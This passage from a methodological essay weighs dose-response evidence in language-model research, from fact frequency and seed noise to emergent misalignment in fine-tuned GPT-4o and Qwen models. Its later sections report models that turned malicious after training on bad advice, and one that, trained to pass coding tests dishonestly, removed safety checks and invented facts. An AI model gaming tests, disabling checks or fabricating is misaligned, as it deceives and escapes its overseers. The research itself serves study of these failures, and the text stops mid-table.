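Rohweder and colleagues also measured how strongly a subject evokes the answer when the prompt doesn't ask for it, using the neutral phrase "is known for" after the subject's name. This measure correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. It is compatible with frequency as an explanation, since frequent co-occurrence may be why France evokes Paris. If so, the strength of this association would be a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide part of the effect of the data.

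Comparing facts within one relation removes many of these differences. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and the model knew both cities for all of them. The LRE for capitals gave the right answer for 7 of the 9 countries in the original dataset and for 5 of the 13 countries they had added, which appear less often in text. The LRE for largest cities had the same success rates. These results are consistent with an effect of frequency, but the sample is small, and rarely mentioned countries also differ from frequently mentioned ones in other ways.

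### Causal estimates from observed counts

Research on model behaviour had also run into the problem of telling correlation from causation. In 2022 Razeghi and colleagues found that language models were better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in their training data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, pointed out that this was only a correlation and tried to estimate causal effects without retraining any models.

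They drew a diagram of what they believed to affect what, from facts in the world to the text, the model and its answers. The diagram indicates which confounders Z to adjust for when estimating the effect of X on Y:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over all values z

In one analysis, Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model answers with the object that appears most often with the subject in the pretraining text, sorting the co-occurrence counts into five bins. They included prompts for which the most frequent object is the wrong answer, such as "Paris is not the capital of". For BERT-base, an early language model, being the most frequent object raised an object's chance of being the answer by 18.5 percentage points. The average was 17.8 points across 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. Untrained models with random weights showed almost no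 effect.

The formula is correct only if Z includes every confounder. Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding "the Achilles heel" of studies like theirs. The close agreement among the 25 copies doesn't rule out confounding, because all of them learned from the same text and would share any bias it caused. A similar adjustment for LREs would also leave few comparable cases, because once an analyst had matched the 25 relations on number of answers, ambiguity and subject matter, hardly any two would differ only in frequency.

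The dose is also uncertain, because two terms can appear together in a text that doesn't state the fact linking them. An article about a train strike, for example, may mention Paris and France without stating that Paris is the capital. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that studies of natural text may overcount exposure to facts for this reason. The share of co-occurrences that state the fact probably varies between relations, so the same 1,000 co-occurrences may represent very different amounts of exposure to it.

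### Changing the counts

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of OLMo 2's pretraining with edited text. They chose facts that the model had first learned in a given stretch and replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact. Accuracy on those facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the object removed the learning completely, but this meant changing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents. In a separate test, moving co-occurrences of subject and object into an earlier stretch made the model learn the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

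Co-occurrence therefore affects what a model learns, but so does other text, including text the model was trained on before the edited stretch. Attributing all of the learning to co-occurrence in an observational study will overstate its effect.

Invented facts allow tighter control because they were absent from the model's earlier training. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, made up 50 pairs of people and continued training the last four layers of three existing models on texts about them. They varied the dose, meaning how often a fact appeared with one person rather than the other, and reversed the assignment within each pair so that differences between the names would cancel out. The models' preference score for the person paired more often with the fact rose at every step across five dose levels, from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5, from 0.00 to 0.06 in Llama-3.2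 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral-3. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* reports that, in models with 360 million weights, accuracy on invented facts grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

These experiments support the claim that frequency changes behaviour. They don't show whether frequency also produces the linear map, because they measured answers rather than LREs, and the constellation example shows that a model can answer well without a good LRE.

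### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would insert invented relations into a pretraining run at assigned frequencies and then measure their LREs. Because each LRE represents a whole relation, the experimenter would have to assign doses to relations rather than to single facts.

She could invent 48 relations, each with 30 subjects, and randomly assign each relation a dose of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 co-occurrences per subject-answer pair. At each dose, four relations would have a different answer for every subject, and four would have only five answers each. Eight more relations, with a different answer for every subject, would get 1,000 co-occurrences per pair plus 15,000 separate mentions of each name. If these eight scored like the relations at the highest dose, the frequency of the names would matter more than their co-occurrence.

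With passages of 50 tokens, this comes to about 750 million tokens. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the tokens in Bordt and Pawelczyk's shared training run, so the experiment could be one of several in such a run. However, their method for teaching invented facts could not be used here, because it lets the outcome influence the dose. Every 1,000 steps, they tested how well the model had learned the facts and adjusted the frequency to keep the result on target, so facts that were harder to learn received more exposures.

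The choice of names can also affect the results. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes invented places such as "Bergadena", assembled from Bergamo and Pasadena, and reports that models forgot more of what they knew when new names overlapped more with real ones. The experimenter should therefore assign names to relations at random, and should also use the same range of sentence patterns throughout.

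If co-occurrence produces linear maps, causality scores will rise with the assigned dose, regardless of the number of answers. Checkpoints would then allow a timing test that natural text cannot, because the frequency of each relation would have been assigned at random. Relations at different doses should become linear after similar numbers of co-occurrences, and so at different times in training. If scores depend on the number of answers and hardly on the dose, the correlation of 0.82 came mostly from differences between the natural relations. A second run with the doses reversed would test each relation at two frequencies, which would help separate the effect of frequency from that of any other property of the relation.

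## Chance, thresholds and reversals in the curve

A dose-response curve is noisy even when doses are randomly assigned. Noise can make measurements that are unrelated to dose rise with it by chance, or put some points of a real trend out of order.

### How often luck produces a trend

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes five models at five doses and records the average activation of one SAE latent in each. If the data has no effect on that latent and the noise is the same at every dose, the five values are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Only one of the 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) rises at every step, so the chance of a perfect rise is 1 in 120, or about 0.8 per cent.

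A perfect rise is good evidence that the trend isn't luck if the researcher chose the latent in advance, but almost worthless if she found it by searching for trends. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-4o has about 2.1 million latents. If each has a 1 in 120 chance of rising perfectly by luck, searching them all would produce about 17,500 such rises. Wang and colleagues didn't select their latents this way. Requiring the same latent to rise perfectly in a second, independent dataset reduces the expected number to about 146 (2.1 million divided by 120²).

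| Number of doses | Chance of a perfect rise | Lucky latents, one dataset | Lucky latents, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 350,000 | 58,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 87,500 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 17,500 | 146 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 2,900 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 in 5,040 | 417 | 0.08 |

The actual number of chance trends could be far from these averages because all the latents come from the same five models. If one model happened to train a little further than its neighbours, thousands of latents will shift at once. One search might find hardly any chance trends and another might find a hundred thousand. For the same reason, the second dataset helps only if the researcher trains five new models on it, since testing the original five on new prompts would reproduce most of the same chance trends.

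A monotone trend can also rest on very little data. Bove, Ruckart and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality study of civilian employees exposed to contaminated drinking water*, followed 4,647 people who had worked at Camp Lejeune, a US Marine base with solvents in its water. They gave monotone trends more weight than other patterns, and found one between vinyl chloride and deaths from leukaemia. The estimated leukaemia death rate in the most exposed group was 1.72 times that in the reference group, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.33 to 8.83. The data were compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect. Even if exposure had no effect, three groups would fall in rising order by chance one time in six.

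### Trend tests and repeated runs

A trend test measures how strongly values tend to rise with dose, without requiring a perfect order. Kendall's tau compares every pair of runs with different doses. A pair scores +1 if the run with the higher dose has the higher value and −1 if it has the lower value, and tau is the average score. To get a p-value, a researcher can shuffle the doses among the runs many times and count how often the shuffled tau is at least as high as the real one. With one run at each of five doses, the p-value cannot be below 1 in 120, however large the effect.

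Repeating each dose with a different random seed makes a perfectly ordered dose-response pattern much less likely to arise by chance. There are 113,400 ways to divide ten runs among five doses, two to each, and only one of them puts every run above all the runs at lower doses. A search of 2.1 million latents would find about 19 such patterns by chance. With three runs per dose, it would probably find none. Ten runs at ten different doses would test order more strictly than two runs at each of five doses, but only repeated runs show how much two models trained at the same dose can differ.

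Models trained in the same way but with different random seeds can differ a lot. The five rank-32 LoRA models that Drake and Eberstadt trained on insecure code gave 4.75, 5.12, 5.50, 2.88 and 0.12 per cent misaligned answers. Sampling 800 answers per model would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation across the five seeds was 2.2. An error bar that reflects only the number of answers is therefore about a third as wide as it should be. If the last of these models had been a study's only run at the highest dose, the effect would have seemed to vanish at that dose.

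Seed noise can easily hide a real trend. Suppose the true value rises by one unit from each dose to the next, and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of one unit. With one run per dose, each neighbouring pair has a 24 per cent chance of appearing in the wrong order, so a curve with five doses will contain about one reversal on average. Averaging four runs per dose reduces the chance for each pair to 8 per cent.

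### Why checkpoints correlate with almost anything

Checkpoints of a single training run are not exchangeable, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. A latent's value therefore wanders from checkpoint to checkpoint instead of scattering around an average. A simple model of this is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. If steps up and down are equally likely, a latent rises at all four steps between five successive checkpoints with probability 1 in 16, so about 131,000 of 2.1 million latents would do so by chance. A latent that drifts steadily upwards for any reason will do so almost every time.

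The statistician Udny Yule drew attention to such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (Xie and Zhu, 2026) proves that using ranks instead of raw values doesn't remove them. For two long, independent random walks, Spearman's rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.47 and Kendall's tau one of about 0.33, and neither shrinks as the walks get longer. With 2,000 observations, a Spearman correlation beyond ±0.044 is significant at the 5 per cent level under the usual test. Most pairs of unrelated walks exceed that threshold, and the share that do approaches 100 per cent as the number of observations grows. Shuffling the observations to get a p-value fails too, because it destroys the dependence between neighbouring observations that caused the problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026)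 extends the result to distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

One way to avoid spurious correlations between quantities that drift during training is to correlate their changes between successive checkpoints instead of their levels. The changes in two unrelated random walks are independent, so ordinary tests work, and a steady drift only adds a constant to the changes, which doesn't affect the correlation. But changes are noisier than levels, so this method can miss slow effects. Comparing separate runs at the same training step avoids the problem altogether but takes more compute.

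### Controls: other directions and other data

All these calculations assume a particular kind of noise. Researchers can avoid such assumptions by looking for the same trend where there shouldn't be one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, recommends testing interpretability findings against null models. These include networks with random weights and data with shuffled labels. For a dose-response trend, a simple null is a set of random directions in the same models:

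p = (1 + number of random directions with a trend at least as strong) / (1 + number of random directions)

If 49 of 999 random directions match the persona direction's trend, p is 0.05.

Random directions are a lenient control. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions overlaps little with any of them. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine of 0.57 between two misalignment directions, taken from models trained on risky financial advice and on dangerous advice about extreme sports. The cosine fell to 0.04 after whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Most of the apparent similarity therefore came from the uneven variation in the activations. Directions with an unrelated meaning, such as sentiment or formality, are a stricter control because this unevenness affects them too.

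A control trained on harmless data is just as necessary. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along the direction from the base model to the instruct model, the version trained to follow instructions. All four of their fine-tuned instruct models moved back towards the base model to a similar degree (cosines of −0.75 to −0.80), whether they had trained on insecure or secure code. Without the secure-code models, this movement could easily have been mistaken for evidence that insecure code erodes a model's safety training. By contrast, when the models were trained with LoRA, insecure code moved them in the persona direction (cosines of 0.11 and 0.15), while secure code hardly moved them along it.

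When an experiment uses SAE latents, the SAE's random seed is another source of chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the activations of GPT-2, a small older model, and varied only the random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent of them. With ten times as much training data, about 8 per cent of latents still reappeared in no more than 5 per cent of the other SAEs.

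These unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, so their averages are noisier. A search that ranks latents by percentage increase will tend to favour them. A trend in one of them may still be real. Unstable latents from different SAEs span much the same subspace and seem to divide it up differently, so the trend may belong to the subspace rather than to the latent. A convincing label doesn't show that a latent is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, yet automatic labelling still produced explanations that scored well.

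### Thresholds that come from a cut-off

Many behavioural measurements count how often a score passes a cut-off. In the scheme that Betley and colleagues introduced and Drake and Eberstadt adopted, a grader scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50.

A cut-off can make a response appear to have a threshold when it has none. Suppose the hidden tendency towards malice varies across answers, with a mean of 3 times the dose and a standard deviation of 1, and a grader flags answers in which it exceeds 3. The last column shows what a stricter grader, with a cut-off of 1, would report.

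| Dose | Mean tendency | Flagged above 3 | Flagged above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.2% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 23% | 89% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 98% |

The hidden tendency rises by the same amount at every step, but with a cut-off of 3, bad data seems to have little effect until it makes up half the training set. With a cut-off of 1, most of its effect seems to come early and then level off. The co-occurrence thresholds for linear relations likewise depend on treating an average score of 0.9 as high.

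A projection on a feature direction has no cut-off, so if it tracked the hidden tendency, it would rise clearly at the first dose, when only about 1 per cent of answers were flagged. The feature would then seem to change before the behaviour, even though the two had changed together.

This can't explain every such gap. In Drake and Eberstadt's fifth run, with 0.12 per cent misaligned answers, activations still moved 6.6 units towards the persona direction, not far below the five-seed average of 7.9. If misalignment depended on this projection through a cut-off like the one in the table, interpolating between the secure-code runs and the other four insecure-code runs would predict roughly 2.5 per cent, or 20 misaligned answers out of 800, but the run produced only one. Something besides the projection must have differed between the seeds.

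Reporting the grader's raw scores avoids the problem. If only the flagged shares are available, a researcher can convert each share into the number of standard deviations between the mean and the cut-off. The third column of the table then becomes −3, −2.25, −1.5, −0.75 and 0, which lie on a straight line.

### Transitions in learning

Some thresholds are real changes in what a model learns. The best-studied example concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained small networks to predict numerical outputs from earlier examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained up to 16 inputs with noisy outputs produced by one hidden linear rule. The dose was the number of different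 rules in the training data, with the total number of prompts held fixed.

A network can solve these puzzles by memorising the training rules and picking the one that fits the examples. It can also work out a rule from the examples alone, as the statistical method ridge regression does, and only this approach works on new rules. As the number of training rules increased, the networks shifted smoothly from the first approach to the second, so the curve itself showed no obvious threshold.

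Raventós and colleagues found a reversal by varying a second factor, the number of prompts per rule. With up to about 16,000 rules, more prompts per rule made the networks behave more like memorisers. With about 33,000 or more, the same change made them behave more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. A scoring cut-off can steepen or flatten a curve, but it wouldn't normally reverse the effect of a second factor. The smooth shift from memorising to ridge regression should become steeper as the number of prompts per rule grows, because adding prompts has opposite effects on either side of the threshold.

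The threshold was lower in a smaller network and fell with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Gu and colleagues likewise found a power-law relationship between model size and how often facts must appear before models start to learn them.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, later found the switch in three kinds of task and explained it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better, but it is a more complex solution, and its complexity grows with the number of tasks. Networks therefore often generalise first and memorise later, after a delay that grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. A threshold measured at one training length may partly reflect too little training. Raventós and colleagues had trained small networks for four times as long without moving the threshold,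 but a delay that grows this quickly could be longer than even those runs.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both a delay in memorisation and a true limit on it. Their networks predicted sequences generated by K different random processes. Below a first threshold in K, the networks learned to memorise before they could learn the general solution. Between the first threshold and a second, K₂, they generalised for a while and then memorised. Above K₂ they seemed to generalise indefinitely, apparently because they could no longer store and retrieve that many processes. The period of generalising was roughly proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance to K₂ roughly quadrupled it. Stopping training too early would therefore lead to an underestimate of K₂.

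Gibson and colleagues also replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the networks' predictions changed. Memorising and generalising used different circuits, and the networks' attention patterns changed at the same points as their predictions. This is much better evidence of a transition than a bend in a curve of test scores.

"Diversity" can also mean how widely the training rules are spread rather than how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied this spread by drawing the rules from caps of different sizes on a sphere, then tested networks on rules from the opposite side. Networks solved these once the edge of the cap was about 120 degrees from its centre, whatever the number of dimensions.

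Near a transition, the same training recipe can produce very different models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last attention layer and output layer of a small Qwen model to random weights, then continued training it on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They trained 80 copies at each dose of exam questions. At 5 per cent, most copies scored close to zero because they hadn't learned the answer format. At 10 per cent, the copies fell into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around 25 per cent or higher. The two groups were still distinct when measured by loss instead of correct answers, so a scoring cut-off did not cause the split.

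With one run per dose, the point where such a curve appears to jump depends on luck. Suppose the chances of success at five doses are 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 per cent. A single series of runs has about a 40 per cent chance of jumping at the third dose, the same chance of jumping at the fourth, and a 10 per cent chance of going up, down and up again. The average of many runs would rise smoothly, but few individual models would score close to that average.

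### Four datasets and a reversal

Drake and Eberstadt used four datasets to test whether more openly harmful training data makes a model more broadly misaligned, as a study of emergent misalignment. They had 200 examples from each dataset rated for how explicitly harmful they were, then fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. The misalignment figures average one run from the base model and one from the instruct model. The last column shows how much a small push along the persona direction changes the fine-tuned model's training loss.

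| Dataset | Rated explicitness | Misaligned answers | Effect of the persona direction on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% | 0.150 |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% | 0.130 |
| Extreme sports advice | 66 | 6.4% | 0.106 |

As the datasets become more explicit, misalignment rises once and then falls twice. The more explicit dataset produced more misalignment in three of the six possible pairs and less in the other three, so Kendall's tau is exactly zero. The choice of dataset could still matter, since the rates range from almost nothing to more than a fifth. A trend test detects only a tendency in one direction, so it can miss a large effect that changes direction.

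This result rules out explicitness as the variable that determines misalignment, at least for these datasets and this model. If misalignment depended only on explicitness and increased with it, the sports advice should have produced the most. Seed noise probably does not explain why it did not. The instruct model trained on bad medical advice gave 22.1, 18.1 and 17.3 per cent misaligned answers across three seeds. If runs on the sports data vary by a similar amount, noise could not plausibly account for a gap of 15 percentage points. The 8-point gap between medical and financial advice could more easily be noise.

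But explicitness might still increase misalignment with everything else held constant. The datasets also differ in subject, and one is code while the others are prose. The rise in the curve comes entirely from comparing code with advice. Among the three advice datasets, misalignment falls as explicitness increases, but chance alone would put three values in that order one time in six. To isolate the effect of explicitness, a researcher could rewrite the same bad medical answers at several levels of explicitness, keep the advice unchanged, and train several seeds at each level.

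Drake and Eberstadt propose instead that misalignment spreads when the persona direction helps the model fit its training data. The last column puts the four datasets in the right order, but four values would do so by chance one time in 24, and this was not the first explanation they tried. Another weakness is that they measured the effect on loss after training, when a model may rely on the persona direction because it has already become broadly misaligned. The effect could therefore be a consequence of misalignment. They describe the result as tentative.

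### When a mechanism predicts a reversal

As in epidemiology, a reversal counts only against mechanisms that predict a monotone curve, and only if it is larger than the noise between seeds. Even then, it may be an artifact of the measurement. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-1 LoRA runs, tripling the middle learning rate lowered the misaligned share of all answers but raised the misaligned share of coherent prose answers. Their figures imply that coherent prose answers fell from about 525 of 800 to about 150, leaving far fewer that could count as misaligned.

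An average over seeds can also reverse. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges in which larger models succeeded less often and had lower average accuracy, even though the average among successful runs kept rising.

Errors in measuring an observed dose can also distort the curve. Bove and colleagues didn't know how much water each worker at Camp Lejeune had drunk, so they also gave weight to non-monotone curves if the most exposed group had a raised death rate. This is reasonable, but a researcher who accepts both monotone and non-monotone curves can't treat the shape as strong evidence.

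Some mechanisms produce a reversal because they combine two opposing effects. This may be why, among steered models trained with different shares of 4chan data, toxicity was lowest at a 10 per cent share. More toxic text in training could make steering more effective but also leave it more toxicity to remove. Almost any curve with a single turn will fit some pair of opposing effects, so this explanation is convincing only if researchers measure each effect separately or predict in advance what will move the turning point.

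A reversal can also show that a behaviour does not simply increase with a feature. Suppose the average projection on a persona direction is 1, 2, 3 and 4 at four doses, while the share of malicious answers is 2, 6, 5 and 3 per cent. If malice depended only on the feature and always rose with it, malice could not fall while the feature was still rising. Unless noise or scoring explains the fall, either the training data also reduces malice by another route, or the feature stops increasing malice once it is strong enough. Setting the feature to 2, 3 and 4 in a single trained model would show which explanation is right.

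## A feature that rises before the behaviour: bad-data mixtures in GPT-4o

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, an SAE latent linked to villainous characters rose at a much lower dose of incorrect answers than misaligned behaviour did. They suggest that such latents could give developers an early warning. The gap's causal implications are less clear, because at least three explanations fit it.

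### The mixtures

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know how much of a training set a developer has to check to avoid emergent misalignment. They varied the dose of bad answers in two series of training sets, one of coding tasks and one of health questions. Every training set had 6,000 examples, so each bad answer replaced a good one. The bad code contained security holes. The bad health advice was subtly wrong. For example, one answer told a person who got nosebleeds in the sauna to take aspirin, which thins the blood, before going in.

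They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader rated each answer from 1 to 5 for evil, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers rated 4 or 5. The researchers replaced incoherent answers with newly sampled ones.

With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the answers (1,500) were bad. With code, it appeared only at 75 per cent (4,500) and was mild. But activation of the latent that Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" had already risen substantially in both series at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. At that level there were 300 bad answers, or about three in each training batch of 64.

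"Before" here means at a lower dose, not earlier in time. Each mixture produced a separate model, and the one trained on 5 per cent bad answers never became malicious. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the latent rises first and malice follows later.

### Choosing ten latents out of two million

Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version that has had no chat training. They narrowed down its latents in stages:

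| Criterion | Latents left |
|---|---|
| Full dictionary | 2.1 million |
| Largest rise after training on bad data | 1,000 |
| Most misalignment when steered at one fixed strength | 40 |
| Most misalignment when steered at a strength chosen for each latent | 10 |

To measure the rise, the researchers compared each latent's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference over nine models. One of these was trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice in different fields. The researchers then took the 1,000 latents that rose most and added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations, at 0.4 times the typical size of the activations in that layer. For the best 40, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

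Latents are numbered by how much they rose, starting with the largest rise. Of the ten that steer misalignment most strongly, the toxic persona is number 10 and the others range from 31 to 573. The nine latents that rose more than the toxic persona are therefore not among those ten. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in four open-weight models. The size of a latent's rise did not correlate with its effect when steered, and latents picked at random from the 200 that had risen most almost never produced misalignment.

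This selection limits how much evidence the dose-response curve can add. The toxic persona latent was selected because it rose in models trained only on bad answers, including insecure code. A comparison of 0 and 100 per cent insecure code was therefore almost bound to show a rise, and only the results at intermediate doses could have turned out differently. The health series is a somewhat more independent test, because its bad answers were subtly wrong, while those used for selection were obviously wrong. The rise is less likely to be due to chance than one found by searching for trends alone, because a latent that rose by chance would rarely also change behaviour when steered.

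To work out what the latent represents, Wang and colleagues looked at the text that activates it most. In web documents, this was mainly speech by morally questionable characters. In chatbot conversations, it included jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules.

### Steering up and down

Steering with the toxic persona direction showed two effects that the mixtures alone could not have shown. Adding the direction to the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious. For example, when asked to design a religion, the steered model proposed one based on sacrifice and power over others. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

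OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that subtracting the direction almost completely suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code, but not after training on bad legal advice. The researchers chose the strongest steering that kept answers coherent, which may be more or less than the amount that training had added, so the remaining misalignment isn't necessarily the part of the effect that bypasses the latent. OpenAI also describes steering as a "blunt instrument", because fine-tuning can change a model in subtler ways than adding one vector.

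Different latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire does increase falsehoods. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. Several features probably mediate the effect of fine-tuning on bad advice, which would make the toxic persona a partial mediator.

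Wang and colleagues also investigated why bad advice strengthens this latent. They added its direction to the original model and measured the loss on each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice, so strengthening the direction is one way for training to fit bad answers better. Unlike Drake and Eberstadt, who made a similar measurement, they used the model before fine-tuning, so misalignment cannot have caused the result.

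### Latents that steer but do not rise

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tracked, across the same mixtures, other latents that steer misalignment. These latents varied smoothly with the dose, but not all of them rose.

This can happen even though only latents that rose could make the list, because the rise used for selection was an average over nine datasets. Eight of those consisted of obviously wrong advice, while the mixtures contained insecure code or subtly wrong advice. A latent can respond to one kind of bad data and not another. For example, the latent for sarcasm in fiction is much more active after training on obviously wrong advice than after training on subtly wrong advice.

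A feature can therefore affect behaviour even if its activation doesn't rise with the share of bad data. In the two-equation model, varying the mixture measures a, the effect of the data on the feature, and steering measures b, the effect of the feature on the behaviour. A latent that steers misalignment but stays flat across the mixtures has a large b and an a of zero. The indirect effect ab is then zero, so the latent can cause misalignment but did not mediate the effect of this data.

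A feature whose activation falls can also mediate the effect, if it normally suppresses the behaviour. In that case a and b are both negative, so their product is positive. A search limited to rising latents would miss such features, so OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The latent that fell furthest is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it seems to represent the model's default character as a helpful assistant. Adding it back to the misaligned models reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all of them, with less than 1 per cent of answers incoherent.

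Many of the latents that best restored alignment had only a limited ability to cause misalignment when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective and the misaligned persona latents as active drivers. Losing a protective feature may matter only when something else is pushing the model towards malicious behaviour. If so, this interaction would make it impossible to give each feature a fixed share of the effect.

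### A raised latent with a misalignment score of zero

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to coding tasks that passed the tests dishonestly, for instance by changing or skipping them. The toxic persona latent was also more active in this model than in one trained on honest answers, though less active than in models trained on bad advice. The cheating model's misalignment score was zero.

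The model's behaviour had changed in other ways. It more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that slowed down its task, and made up facts about events after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues regard the raised latent as suggestive evidence that it could serve as an early warning, and this model did have problems to detect.

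The latent may not have caused all of these changes. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model remove safety checks and invent facts more often, but did not increase its false answers about tools. For the false answers, the raised latent looks like a by-product. A latent can therefore mediate one behaviour, such as sabotage, without mediating another, such as deception.

The toxic persona latent can also stay fairly inactive while a model gives many misaligned answers. This happened in some GPT-4o models trained on human-written data, after only five to ten training steps. These models also produced a lot of incoherent text, and harmless datasets had nearly as much effect as harmful ones. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. If so, the latent detects one cause of misaligned answers rather than misaligned answers in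 general.

### Overall drift in two Llama models

A small exploratory experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters found a similar gap using a cruder measure. The training sets contained 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent bad medical advice, with good advice making up the rest. The measure was the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between each model's activations and those of a model trained only on good advice, for the same prompts at the same layer.

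This drift reached 28 per cent of its full-dose value at a dose of 5 per cent, and 45 per cent at a dose of 10 per cent. AI judges flagged a meaningful share of answers to open-ended questions only at the full dose. A search for more revealing questions lowered that threshold to a dose of 50 per cent.

Drift is weaker evidence than a rise in a named feature, mainly because a distance has no direction. A model that has drifted 28 per cent as far as the fully dosed one could have moved in a different direction. Anything that distinguishes the bad answers from the good ones also adds to the distance. Bad medical advice might, for example, sound more confident or tell people to see a doctor less often. The toxic persona latent's meaning was established from other text, and the latent rose as that meaning would predict.

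Changing only the random seed would also produce some drift, because a distance from a reference model can't be negative, whereas a latent can rise or fall by chance. A researcher needs to know how much drift the seed produces before attributing the drift at 5 per cent to the dose.

The shape of the drift curve also depends on the unit. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so 28 per cent of the full distance corresponds to about 53 per cent of the full angle. The early change therefore looks nearly twice as large when measured by angle, which is an equally reasonable scale.

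One advantage of drift is that researchers don't have to pick it out of 2.1 million candidates. But drift is a distance, so it can't be added to a model's activations. To test whether the change it measures matters, a researcher would first have to turn that change into a direction, and would then face the same questions as with any other feature.

### Three readings of the early rise

The toxic persona latent may cause malice only once it is strong enough, perhaps because a malicious character has to outweigh the helpful assistant before it affects the answer. On this reading, a dose of 5 per cent strengthens the latent without reaching that threshold. If the threshold is the same for all kinds of bad data, malice should appear at the same latent strength in the health and code series, even though the code series needs three times as much bad data to reach it. Timing within a training run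 may also support this reading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that narrow bad data engages a set of persona directions at the first training step, though a by-product could appear just as early.

The latent could instead be a by-product that bad answers strengthen from the lowest dose, while other changes in the weights cause the malice at higher doses. The steering results show that the latent can affect behaviour. But steering shifted activations by as much as three-quarters of their typical size, and the rise during training may be much smaller, so the latent might contribute little to the malice that training produces.

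The third possibility is that the latent is a more sensitive measure than the misalignment score. Behaviour may also change at 5 per cent, but by too little for the grader to detect. The latent's value is an average over every token of the conversations, whereas an answer counts towards the misalignment score only if it passes a cut-off, and a cut-off alone can make a gradual change look like a threshold. Small samples can also hide a low rate of misalignment. If a model gives 1,000 answers and none is misaligned, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent.

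| Test | Cause with a threshold | By-product | More sensitive instrument |
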